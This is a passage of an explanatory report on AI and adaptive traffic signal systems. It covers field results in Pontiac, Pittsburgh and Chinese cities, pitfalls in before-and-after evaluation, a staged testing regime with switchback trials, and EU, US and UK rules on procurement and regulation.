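| Delay, all movements (seconds) | 21.8 | 18.8 (−13.7%) | **18.0** (−17.4%) | 18.2 (−16.3%) |
| Stops, all movements | 0.44 | 0.38 (−14.9%) | **0.35** (−20.4%) | 0.36 (−18.6%) |
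| Delay, Telegraph Road through traffic (seconds) | 13.5 | 11.5 (−14.5%) | **11.2** (−17.2%) | 11.9 (−11.9%) |

The 17.4% is not a gain over the conventional retiming. Compared directly with the conventional plans, the first probe-based plans saved 0.8 seconds per vehicle, or about 4%. The revised plans had less total delay than the conventional ones, but through traffic on Telegraph Road did slightly worse. The revised plans were better in the morning and at midday but worse from 15:00 to 19:00, when average delay was 23.4 seconds, against 21.1 with the conventional plans.

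Jerome and colleagues built their plans from data collected before the consultant's work, so that both methods started from the same traffic. As a result, their "before" and "after" measurements are 17 months apart, and no similar road was left unchanged to show how traffic had changed over that time. The last measurement covers little more than a week in summer, because roadworks had closed lanes until mid-July.

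The two methods differed most clearly at midday. The consultant lengthened the cycle from 100 to 120 seconds, while the probe-based model predicted that 100 was still best. Huron Street, the busiest side street, also runs on a 100-second cycle, so keeping that length let the signals stay coordinated with it. Westbound delay there fell by almost 40 seconds.

Jerome and colleagues estimate that their method costs $2,754 per junction, compared with $4,210 for conventional retiming. General Motors supplied the data for the trial, so the estimate uses a price quote from another company.

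### Inferring a queue from 7% of vehicles

If twenty cars arrive in a lane during each cycle and 7% report their positions, the software receives positions from only one or two of them. It cannot count the queue, but it can use the path of one car to infer something about the others. If a car stops 35 metres before the stop line and each queued car takes up about 7 metres, five cars are ahead of it. If a car drives through without stopping, no queue was blocking it when it arrived.

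The software then overlays many cycles from the same time of day. With a 100-second cycle, one hour on each of 15 weekdays gives 540 cycles and about 750 reporting cars. The model uses these data to estimate how arrivals are spread over the cycle, then scales the arrival rate until its calculated delay matches the observed delay. It can then calculate the delay under other cycle lengths and offsets.

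On Telegraph Road the model also had to estimate when each green began, because the main road gets its green early if the side street has no more cars. Drivers in a queue start one after another, so the movement spreads back along the queue as a wave. If a car 50 metres back starts to move at 8:00:10 and the wave travels at 5 metres per second, the light turned green at 8:00:00.

This approach reconstructs traffic on a typical day rather than the current queue, so it suits periodic retiming. It also avoids some of the bias from uneven reporting rates, because where a car stops indicates how long the queue ahead of it is, whatever share of drivers report.

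The same team had earlier tested the method on fixed-time signals in Birmingham, Michigan. Wang reports in *Traffic light optimization with low penetration rate vehicle trajectory data* that delay fell by up to 20% and stops by up to 30%. Jerome and colleagues give 40% for stops in what appears to be the same test.

### Surtrac in Pittsburgh

Surtrac, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, plans ahead as described in the section on signal control. Each junction updates its schedule as often as once a second and sends its expected outflow to neighbouring junctions. The first nine junctions, in the East Liberty district, began using it in June 2012.

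Drivers made timed runs along the twelve busiest routes in March, under the old signals, and again in June, under the new ones. According to the US Department of Transportation's *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements* (2013), travel time fell by 26%, waiting time by 41% and the number of stops by 31%. Traffic was about 5% heavier in June, which would normally make trips slower.

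The size of the gain depended on what Surtrac replaced. Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013), in *SURTRAC*, explain that the old signals followed coordinated plans in the rush hours and ran as separate actuated signals at other times. Travel time fell by 33% and stops by 53% at midday, when the old signals were uncoordinated, compared with 23% and 9% in the evening rush hour. An ordinary coordinated plan might have produced part of the midday gain. The routes that became slower were generally those that the old rush-hour plans had favoured.

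A separate team later used test drives and commercial probe data to compare traffic at 23 Pittsburgh junctions with Surtrac on and off. With Surtrac on, stops fell significantly and some westbound trips became faster in the rush hours, but westbound speeds on one of the two main streets fell at midday. Carnegie Mellon researchers helped to collect the data, so the evaluation was not fully independent. *Real-Time Traffic Control for Urban Environments*, the developers' study of nine additional junctions, reports gains similar to those of the first pilot. Route Fifty's *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* (2022) reports that Pittsburgh was planning to install the system at nearly 150 junctions.

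### What before-and-after comparisons miss

Cities tend to retime the junctions that are doing worst, and some of those would have improved anyway. Jerome and colleagues describe a project in which Purdue University and Indiana's transport department scanned more than 2,000 signals, changed timings at nine, and cut average delay by up to 53 seconds. If 2,000 junctions all had a true average delay of 30 seconds, but each week's measurement varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the worst nine would average about 45 seconds one week and about 30 the next, even if nobody touched them. Real junctions differ in their true average delay, so chance would explain less of a real improvement than it does in this example.

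A comparison group helps to separate the two effects:

effect = change at retimed junctions − change at similar junctions left alone.

If delay falls from 45 to 36 seconds at the retimed junctions, and from 45 to 40 seconds at junctions that had the same delay but kept their old plans, the retiming accounts for four seconds of the nine-second reduction.

Traffic also changes between the before and after measurements. Chandler, Arizona, switched on a new signal system at nine junctions in November 2020, when the pandemic had changed how much people drove. Ma, Karimpour and Wu (2023), in *A Causal Inference Approach to Eliminate the Impacts of Interfering Factors*, matched hours in Christmas week 2020 with hours before the switch that had similar traffic counts. Westbound speeds rose by 1.5 and 1.7 mph on the two stretches they measured. Eastbound speeds fell by 0.3 and 1.0 mph, which could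 be chance. Matching removes differences in the number of cars but not in the weather or in why people travel. An hour in September with the same count may include more commuters and fewer shoppers than one in Christmas week.

Switching the same equipment between two modes within a few weeks avoids much of this problem. The Federal Highway Administration's *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* describes such a test at six junctions around Power Road in Mesa, Arizona. Under adaptive control, test drives were 2 to 16 seconds slower on seven routes and 20 seconds faster on an eighth. Differences were also negligible in data from Bluetooth detectors, which recorded over 4,000 trips on each of six routes. The city wanted good coordination in both directions, but adaptive control made trips more reliable in one direction and less reliable in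 the other. This was a harder comparison than Pittsburgh's at midday because the alternative was a coordinated plan.

A change that helps one junction may also send its queue to another with less room, a risk Franklin-Hodge raises because Green Light does not analyse whole corridors. For example, if 1,000 cars each save 5 seconds at the first junction and 800 of them lose 4 seconds at the next, the net saving is only 36% of the saving at the first junction. Drivers may also switch to the faster street, which changes traffic on roads that nobody measured.

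Short studies miss problems that develop later. Jerome and colleagues report that some US agencies had to return to fixed-time plans because the original settings of their adaptive systems could not handle long-term changes in traffic. Only 2% to 5% of US junctions with signals have adaptive control, partly because of its cost.

### Beijing and other Chinese cities

Chinese cities have installed newer systems at more junctions. The figures for Beijing's Chaoyang district come from Beijing Daily, whose account of the five software agents appears in the opening section. Those for Haidian come from the same newspaper's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). *Beijing's autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People's Republic of)* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a third district, Tongzhou. Shanghai's police announced their result in January, according to *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's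 traffic battle* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026).

| Place | Junctions | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, Chaoyang | 62 | Delay at main junctions down by 15% or more on average; stops on arterial roads down 25.2% |
| Beijing, Haidian | 19, with results for 13 | Speed up about 21%; congestion index down about 19% |
| Beijing, Tongzhou | Not stated | Average speed up 15.6%; travel time on main roads down 32.5% |
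| Shanghai | 360 | Average speed up 12.9% |

The Beijing figures don't include measurement dates or a comparison with junctions that kept their old timings. The Chaoyang system began in June and the newspaper published the results on 26 August, so much of the "after" period fell in the school holidays. If the "before" period was in spring, lighter holiday traffic may explain part of the improvement.

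Results also depend on which roads and hours are measured. Outside rush hours, drivers on Chaoyang Road used to stop 18 or 19 times on a round trip past 58 signals and now stop seven or eight times, a fall of about 60%, compared with 25.2% for arterial roads. In Tongzhou, a 15.6% rise in speed would shorten a trip of fixed length by only 13.5%, so the 32.5% fall in travel time must describe different roads or hours.

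Haidian's system replaced fixed timings and can lengthen a green light by up to 15 seconds when a junction is congested. Max pressure, a much simpler rule, also did far better than fixed timings in the simulations described earlier, so the district's 21% gain in speed does not show that it needed a complex system.

A 2025 study in *Nature Communications* estimated what adaptive signals could do in China's 100 most congested cities. *How Big Data Could Reduce Traffic Carbon Emissions* (Critchley, 2025) reports that the study used recorded traffic speeds from the Gaode Map navigation service and road layouts from OpenStreetMap. The study simulated the effects and did not test them by retiming signals across the 100 cities. In the simulations, adaptive signals shortened trips by 11% at peak times and 8% at other times, cut carbon dioxide emissions by 31.73 million tonnes, and produced benefits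 worth $31.82 billion a year for a cost of $1.48 billion.

Field pilots in Hangzhou and Nanchang, cited alongside the study, cut delay by 15% using simple methods such as Webster's formula. Because delay is only part of a trip, total trip time falls by a smaller percentage. If a 20-minute trip includes 5 minutes of delay, a 15% cut in delay saves 45 seconds, or less than 4% of the trip.

Hangzhou also uses City Brain, an AI platform that manages traffic across the city. *Optimizing Urban Mobility in Hangzhou* (Guo and Leong, 2025) is a case study of its results and governance. A case study of one city can show how traffic changed after the platform arrived, but not how it would have changed without it. City Brain still lacks the kind of on-and-off comparison that researchers made in Pittsburgh.

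### Pedestrians, cyclists, buses and crashes

Most of these measurements cover motor vehicles. Boston's figures rely largely on phone data, Pontiac's on data from one manufacturer's cars and Pittsburgh's first results on data from test cars. Pedestrians and cyclists noticed longer waits at Surtrac junctions while cars idled less, according to Popular Science's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights*. The magazine attributes the longer waits to cameras that mainly monitored vehicles.

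Longer cycles can cause the same problem without any sensor bias. Suppose a crossing gives pedestrians a 20-second window in each cycle to start walking, and people arrive at random. The average wait is 32 seconds with a 100-second cycle and 42 seconds with a 120-second cycle, the length the Pontiac consultant chose for midday. The Pontiac trial respected minimum crossing times but did not measure how long pedestrians waited. The Urbanist (2018) quotes guidance from the US National Association of City Transportation Officials that recommends limiting adaptive control to suburban areas and event venues, partly because it can lengthen cycles.

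In Hamm, Germany, cameras detect approaching cyclists and pedestrians, and software tries to give them a green light first. After complaints about long queues of cars, the city returned to conventional signal timing between 15:30 and 17:30, according to heise online's *AI traffic lights in Hamm to work without AI in the afternoon*. The suspension shows that the city found the delay to drivers unacceptable, but not whether the total waiting time of everyone at the crossing had risen.

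None of the figures above separates buses from cars or counts passengers instead of vehicles, even though Pittsburgh's 2022 plan aimed to reduce the time buses spend idling.

Crash data are rarer still. Police in Chengdu reported that the accident rate fell 33.8% along 3.1 kilometres of Machao Road after they installed adaptive signals, according to OECD's *AI-Powered Traffic Lights Slash Congestion and Accidents in Chengdu* (2025), a machine-written summary. Crashes on a short road vary a great deal by chance. If a road averages 20 crashes in a given period, nearly a third of such periods will have 15 or fewer, or 25 or more. A chance drop from 25 crashes to 15 would be a fall of 40%, so judging the Chengdu figure requires a longer record and the number of crashes behind it.

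Boston's engineers make some of these trade-offs when they review Green Light's suggestions. Many streets also have separate signals for cyclists, leaving less of the signal cycle to redistribute. Franklin-Hodge regards how to balance pedestrians' waiting time against drivers' as a choice about values.

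## Testing and approving a system before it runs a public service

Most cities have measured how well their new signal systems work after installing them, when removing them is expensive. Cheaper tests can find many faults earlier. Each test below can find problems that the previous ones cannot, but the later tests put more of the public at risk.

| Test | What it can reveal | What counts as failure |
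|---|---|---|
| Offline, on past records | Forecast errors by condition, place and age of the model | A simple baseline does better in a condition the city often meets |
| Simulation with deliberate gaps | How control copes with delays, dead detectors and odd demand | Longer waits than the present signals under a fault the city expects |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Whether the real controller obeys, refuses and falls back correctly | Any illegal display, or a late fallback |
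| Shadow mode | Late data, real sensor faults, software crashes | Missed deadlines, or safeguards blocking more than an agreed share of choices |
| Limited street trial | The effect on people who use the street | No gain on the main outcome, or harm beyond a set limit on another |
| Gradual extension | Changed routes, slow effects, unsuitable sites | The gain disappears at new sites, or queues move elsewhere |

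The city should write down its limits for approving a system before it sees any test results. A system that fails goes back to the earliest test that the repair could affect. For example, a retrained forecaster starts again with offline tests, while a replaced modem needs only the hardware test.

### Offline tests

An offline test runs the model on past records and compares its forecasts with what happened. The city should split the records by date, for example by training on 2024 and 2025, tuning on the first three months of 2026 and testing on the months after that. With a random split, a model can train on the counts from 8:00 and 8:10 and be tested on 8:05, so it fills a gap between two known numbers instead of forecasting.

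The replay should also hide every reading that had not yet arrived at the time being replayed. The time stamp on a record is not enough for this, as Alfalah's British power forecasts showed. Each record needs a second time stamp showing when it reached the city's server. If the archive has none, logging arrivals for a few weeks will show the usual delays, and the replay can hold each reading back by that much.

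Every result should include simple baselines and separate figures for each regime. Suppose a model's MAE is 4 cars on 355 ordinary days and 12 on ten public holidays, while the historical average has MAEs of 6 and 8. Over the year the model looks better, with an MAE of 4.2 against 6.1, but on holidays its error is 50% higher than the historical average's. The city could use the historical average on those ten days, as Bishi and colleagues did for San Diego's weekends, but it would only know to do so if the results showed holidays separately.

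Forecasts during incidents need a more lenient standard, since even accurate models did badly in Nguyen and Le's tests and no model can foresee most crashes. A fairer test is whether the model does better than repeating the last reading once the crash is visible in the data. For intervals at the onset of congestion, the simple lookup that Wang, Sun and colleagues used is a realistic standard. A supplier's model fails if a lookup on the city's own data does better.

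To test a model on sites it was not trained on, the city holds back all the detectors along a corridor. If it held back scattered detectors, the model could infer most of their readings from neighbouring ones. In a new district, the model may lose some performance, but less than Shahin and colleagues measured between Florida and Tallinn. The city can also stop updating a model and score it one, three, six and twelve months later. How quickly its performance declines should determine the retraining schedule. The yearly tests by Yin and colleagues do not measure this decline.

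If a supplier scores twenty versions on the test months and submits the best, part of that score is luck. The city can prevent this by withholding its latest records and using them to score one version once. Before paying for a better forecast to feed a signal controller, the city should also run the perfect-information check that Long and colleagues ran.

### Simulation, then a real controller on a bench

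A simulator should reproduce the faults in the city's maintenance records. If 5% of detectors are out on a normal day, the test should remove 5%, 10% and 20% of them. The benchmark by Al Rafi and colleagues showed how harmful a delayed phase change can be, so every run should include the delay. The simulator should introduce faults separately as well as together, because a remedy in the same benchmark helped in one case and did harm in the other.

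A traffic control system has to beat the existing signals in simulation after an engineer has retimed them, over many runs with different random arrivals. The runs should include a concert crowd and a closed lane as well as ordinary rush hours. The simulator also needs to include pedestrians, because otherwise the test will favor long signal cycles that keep them waiting.

A hardware-in-the-loop bench, with a controller of the type on the street, lets an engineer provoke the failures that nobody wants to try at a live junction:

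- Unplug the link to the central software during a green, and again during a yellow.
- Send a command with a ten-minute-old time stamp.
- Request a green shorter than the pedestrian crossing time.
- Set the controller's clock 15 seconds wrong.
- Cut the power and restore it.

The city can write down the correct response to each of these in advance. The bench also measures the true delay between a request and the change of lights. If the delay is 25 seconds and the simulation assumed none, the simulation has to be rerun with the measured delay. The bench test still doesn't include real drivers or real detectors in the rain.

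### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the system receives live data and makes decisions, but does not control the traffic lights. This is its first test on the city's actual data feed, including gaps, late packets and broken detectors. The Nashville speed-limit policy went through this stage.

A controller that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day at each junction, or 86,400 in a month. If the safeguards would have blocked one in a thousand, engineers have about 86 cases to review. Those cases show whether the policy chooses odd actions only when a detector fails or also in ordinary traffic. Forecast errors well above the offline figures usually mean that the live data differ from the archive, perhaps because live readings arrive later or because the archive contains readings corrected overnight.

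For a pure forecast, shadow mode is close to a complete test, because the actual value is known soon afterwards. An ambulance service can compare a month of forecasts with a month of calls, since the forecast does not change who falls ill. The test is weaker where acting on the forecast changes the record, as when police send out patrols or a grid operator asks customers to use less power.

Shadow mode cannot measure the benefit of a new signal controller, because the old controller still runs the lights. Suppose the new system would have given a side street a green at 8:00, but the old controller did not. At 8:02 the queue is still there, and the new system would again give it a green. If the light had changed at 8:00, that queue would have gone and another might have formed. From the first disagreement onwards, the new system is responding to traffic that its own decisions would not have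 produced. Engineers can judge individual disagreements, but a total of "seconds saved" from shadow mode has little meaning.

### The smallest street trial

In a switchback trial, a whole junction or district switches between the old and new systems at random times. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) explains why ride-hailing companies use this design. If a company tries new prices on half the drivers in a city, their behaviour affects the other half, so comparing the two groups does not show what would happen if all drivers got the new prices. Drivers at a junction also share lights and queues, so the city randomises the times at which the whole junction uses each system, instead of assigning drivers to different systems.

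The simplest version uses matched pairs of days. The city pairs each Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday of one week with the same weekday in the next, then repeats this in weeks three and four. For each pair, it tosses a coin to decide which day gets the new system. The table shows invented results for average delay per vehicle, in seconds.

| Pair | Old system | New system | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
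| Tuesdays, weeks 1 and 2 | 42 | 39 | 3 |
| Wednesdays, weeks 1 and 2 | 45 | 41 | 4 |
| Thursdays, weeks 1 and 2 | 44 | 43 | 1 |
| Tuesdays, weeks 3 and 4 | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Wednesdays, weeks 3 and 4 | 47 | 42 | 5 |
| Thursdays, weeks 3 and 4 | 43 | 40 | 3 |

If the two systems were equally good, each pair would be equally likely to favour either one. The new system would then have a (1/2)⁶ = 1/64 chance of winning all six pairs and the same chance of losing all six. A two-sided sign test adds the two chances to give 2/64, or about 0.03, which is below the usual limit of 0.05. With only five pairs, even five wins give 2/32, or about 0.06, so the trial cannot pass this test however large the savings are.

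Six pairs of days also leave no room for a loss. A single loss raises the p-value to 14/64, or 0.22, and a trial needs nine pairs to allow for one. If the new system would win 80% of pairs in the long run, it has only a 26% chance of winning all six. With twenty pairs, 15 wins are enough, and its chance of reaching that number is about 80%. Twenty pairs take eight weeks of weekdays.

More traffic does not give a trial more independent assignments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) describes a pricing trial with 20,000 ride requests in 20 blocks, which has only 20 independent assignments. Similarly, a trial over six pairs of days at a junction that serves 30,000 cars a day has only six.

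### Carry-over and what to discard

A city that alternates between two traffic-control systems by day may want to switch every few hours instead, to get more test blocks. But frequent switching can cause carry-over, where the system used in one block affects the next block's results. If the old system leaves a queue of thirty cars per lane, and the new one clears three more cars per lane than arrive in each 100-second cycle, the queue lasts nearly 17 minutes. That delay counts against the new system, although the old one caused it.

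Delay carried over from the previous system shrinks the measured difference between the two. Suppose the true average delay is 60 seconds under the old system and 48 under the new, and the first quarter of every block still shows the previous system's delay. If the systems strictly alternate, the new one averages 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 48 = 51 seconds and the old one 57, so the measured saving is 6 seconds instead of 12. Discarding the first quarter of each block gives the correct saving of 12 seconds.

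If the carry-over is longer than a block, discarding the affected data leaves nothing. Liu and Zhong join neighbouring blocks into sections before the trial, keep only the sections in which the coin gave every block the same system, and drop the start of each. With fair coins and sections of r blocks, a share of 2^(1−r) is kept on average. For example, with one-hour blocks and 90 minutes of carry-over, 12 hours contain six two-block sections. On average three are kept, each with half an hour of usable data. Three-hour blocks would give four blocks, each with 90 minutes of usable data. A city that suspects long carry-over should therefore choose longer blocks.

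Liu and Zhong also test how long carry-over lasts by checking whether results late in a block still depend on which system ran before it. They try successively longer durations until the data no longer contradict one. The test can show that 30 minutes is too short, but it cannot prove that 60 is long enough, because a small trial may miss carry-over that remains. They also warn against using the same data to choose the discard period and measure the main effect. A city can set the period beforehand using a pilot week or a simulation of how long queues take to clear.

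Anticipation, when a future block affects the present one, is a smaller problem at a junction, but a published schedule could cause it. Drivers may put off a trip if they know that the new system runs tomorrow. To avoid this, the city can announce the trial and its dates without saying which system runs when.

### How often to switch

Frequent switching spreads disturbances more evenly between the two systems. If rain adds 10 seconds to everyone's delay all day, it affects only one system's results in a trial that switches daily, but both systems' results in a trial that switches at midday. Wen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments*, found that faster switching tends to give more precise estimates when carry-over is weak and disturbances persist through the day, as they mostly did in data from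 a ride-sharing company. When carry-over was strong, alternating whole days or switching infrequently worked best.

A first trial of traffic signals can alternate between the old and new systems by whole days, switching at 3:00 a.m., when there is almost no queue and little data has to be discarded. A city that needs an answer faster can also switch at midday and discard the first half-hour of data afterwards. Ride-sharing companies look for effects of 0.5% to 2% in trials that seldom last more than two weeks, according to Wen and colleagues. Replacing a signal system is worthwhile only for a larger gain, so a modest trial can be enough if the claimed gain is 15%, but not if it is the 4% that Jerome and colleagues found over conventional retiming.

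Several districts can share one trial. Missault, Masoero and colleagues (2025) designed a shared trial for products in an online shop in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation*. A fixed share of the products gets the new treatment at every step, and each product gets it equally often. In a city, four districts could take part for four weeks, with two using the new system each week and each district using it for two weeks in total. A storm or holiday would then affect both systems equally. In the paper's simulations and shop data, this balance gave more accurate estimates than randomising every product and period separately.

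The method assumes that treating one unit does not affect another. Queues spread between neighbouring junctions, so each unit has to be a whole corridor or district, with some distance between units.

### Outcomes beyond vehicle delay

The data usually decide what a trial measures. The sensors in Chandler, Arizona, could tell bicycles, pedestrians and buses from cars, but Ma and colleagues used only the counts of passenger cars driving straight through. A switchback trial should record at least these outcomes as well as vehicle delay:

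- the average and longest wait of pedestrians, from push buttons or cameras
- delay per bus passenger
- the longest queue on each side street, and how often it blocks another junction
- near misses and red-light running
- fire and ambulance travel times

A trial that tests ten outcomes at the 0.05 level has a 40% chance of at least one false finding if the system has no effect and the outcomes are independent. The city should therefore choose one main outcome and set a limit on how much worse each of the others may get.

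A result that is not significant does not prove that such a limit holds. Suppose the limit for pedestrians is 3 extra seconds, and in the six pairs their average wait changes by +1, +6, −2, +5, +4 and −1 seconds. The sign test gives p = 0.69, so the increase is not significant. But the average rise is 2.2 seconds, and half the pairs exceeded the limit. The trial was too short to show that the system keeps the increase in pedestrians' waits within the limit.

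A short trial cannot measure a traffic control system's effect on crashes, because crashes are too rare. A junction that averages two injury crashes a year averages about 0.15 in four weeks. Trials can count near misses instead, but it is uncertain how well these track injuries at a given junction.

### Extending the system

Drivers may take months to find a faster street, longer than a switchback trial lasts. Extending the system gradually covers this longer period if the city chooses the order of junctions at random. If 60 junctions get the system in four waves of 15, those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Starting with the worst junctions would spoil the comparison, though it is politically tempting.

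Traffic counts on parallel streets show whether the system has shortened queues or moved them to other streets. The city also needs to pause after each wave of the rollout for long enough to see how the system handles the conditions that worry it most, such as the return to school in September.

### Rules for daily operation

Conditions keep changing after approval, so the city needs a rule for going back to the old timings. Some problems should trigger the return immediately, without waiting for a person, such as stale data, too many dead detectors or a request that breaks a safety rule. Triggers based on performance have to be slower. If average delay at a junction is 40 seconds and varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 4, a rule that restores the old plan after one day above 48 seconds would be triggered by chance on 2.3% of days. Across 60 junctions, that is one or two false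 alarms a day. Requiring two such days in a row cuts this to about one a month if the days are independent, but it lets a real problem continue for an extra day.

Monitoring should use the same regimes as the offline test, for example by comparing Saturdays with Saturdays, and should run the baseline alongside the model. The audit by Bishi and colleagues showed that errors are a better warning sign than unusual inputs. The monitor also needs a data source that the controller does not use, so that one dead detector cannot give both bad data.

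A city can retrain its model on a fixed schedule, which worked well enough on the traffic benchmark described earlier. Because a retrained model may be better on average but worse on holidays, it should repeat the offline tests and then spend a week or two in shadow mode while the previous version keeps running. The previous version should stay available in case the city needs to switch back. The city can also run the old signal timings on one randomly chosen day a month, which gives twelve comparisons a year. If the new system saves 3 seconds for each of 10,000 cars a day at a junction, each day on the old timings adds about eight vehicle-hours of delay there.

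Logs should record the model's version, the inputs with their arrival times, each decision, every intervention by a safeguard or an operator, and what the lights displayed. At one kilobyte per decision and one decision every 30 seconds, a junction produces about a gigabyte of logs a year, which is easy to store.

A named person on each shift should have the authority to switch the system off without asking the supplier. The supplier's hotline may be busy when the city most needs it, as Waymo's was during San Francisco's power cut. Rehearsing the shutdown every few months shows whether the switch works and whether the old signal timing plans need updating.

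### What a small city can afford

Most of this testing takes about as long for 10 junctions as for 600. If the tests take 60 working days, that is a tenth of a day per junction in a city with 600 junctions and five days per junction in a town with 12. Conventional retiming of those 12 would cost about $50,000 at Jerome and colleagues' price. A small town should often choose retiming, or actuated signals with working detectors, instead of a machine-learning system.

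Towns with the same controller and software version can share a hardware test, which a state or regional agency could run once for all of them. Each town has to run its own shadow mode and street trial, because the detectors, data feed and streets are local. Neither needs much money, since the precision of a switchback trial depends more on the number of time blocks than on the number of junctions. A basic trial needs only a coin to assign the time blocks, a calendar to schedule them and a travel-time feed to measure the results.

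Systems with less control can also need less testing. If software only proposes signal timings and an engineer enters them, the bench test adds little. A before-and-after count with a comparison street may be enough, provided the engineer has time to reject bad proposals.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act allows uses it lists as high-risk only under certain conditions. In infrastructure, the list covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Much of the machine learning used in city management therefore falls outside these conditions.

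An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. The new definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers components that have a safety function or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. Systems used solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or convenience do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds that whether a system has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider gives it.

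A timing optimiser that aims to cut delay would therefore probably fall outside the category if independent equipment at the junction enforces crossing times and prevents conflicting greens. It would probably fall inside if its failure could shorten a pedestrian's clearance time. In water supply, forecasting software that schedules pumps to save electricity looks like optimisation, while software that keeps pressure within safe limits looks like a safety component. The wording leaves room for dispute over systems in between, such as one whose failure delays ambulances.

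The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation before the July amendment, state that keeping a person in the loop does not change a system's classification. The draft also treats a group of linked AI agents that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system, so a supplier could not avoid the rules by splitting diagnosis, optimisation and control into separate programs. Software that classifies emergency calls or dispatches crews is listed separately as high-risk, whether or not it is a safety component.

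These duties are not yet in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Late technical standards were one reason for the postponement. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

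Once the duties apply, the operator of a high-risk system will have to keep its logs for at least six months and appoint competent people to oversee it. The rules for infrastructure are lighter than for most other high-risk categories. The provider checks its own compliance, and the operator does not have to assess the effect on fundamental rights. Infrastructure systems are registered nationally instead of in the EU database, and national authorities supervise them even where the EU's AI Office oversees other products of the same company.

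Article 60 requires a testing plan for a street trial of a high-risk system before its launch. The trial can last six months and can be extended once by another six. The article also requires informed consent from participants, which is hard to get from everyone who drives through a junction.

The Act does not require providers to show that a system outperforms a simple rule or shortens waiting times, even if the system is high-risk. An optimiser outside the high-risk category is also exempt from the Act's accuracy and logging requirements.

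### American funding rules, British records and city contracts

In the United States, a regulation adopted in 2001 (23 CFR 940) requires a systems-engineering analysis for intelligent transport projects that use money from the federal Highway Trust Fund. The analysis, scaled to fit the project, sets out requirements, alternatives, each agency's role, the applicable standards and test procedures, and the resources for running the system afterwards.

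The rule would make a city write down what the system is for, which is a good start on setting the limits in the table above. It does not limit forecast error or require a shadow period or a street trial. It also does not cover a city that pays with its own money, and because it applies to projects, it may never cover a model that the supplier retrains two years later.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies to publish what an algorithmic tool does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses and how people oversee it. The government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024. Local councils, which run most traffic signals, can publish records voluntarily. A record helps residents ask questions, but even a complete and accurate one doesn't guarantee that anyone has tested the system.

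A city can use its procurement contract to require evidence from the supplier about a system. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies that began in San José, offers a fact sheet for suppliers to describe their training data, performance and known limits. The European Commission has published model clauses for buying AI, developed from the city of Amsterdam's clauses. With both, cities mostly get the supplier's own account of its product, with figures from other cities.

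A city can add its own tests to either template. The contract could tie payment to the results of the street trial and of the offline test on records the supplier has never seen. It could also require notice before any model update, give the city ownership of the logs, and keep the old timing plans on the controllers after the supplier leaves.
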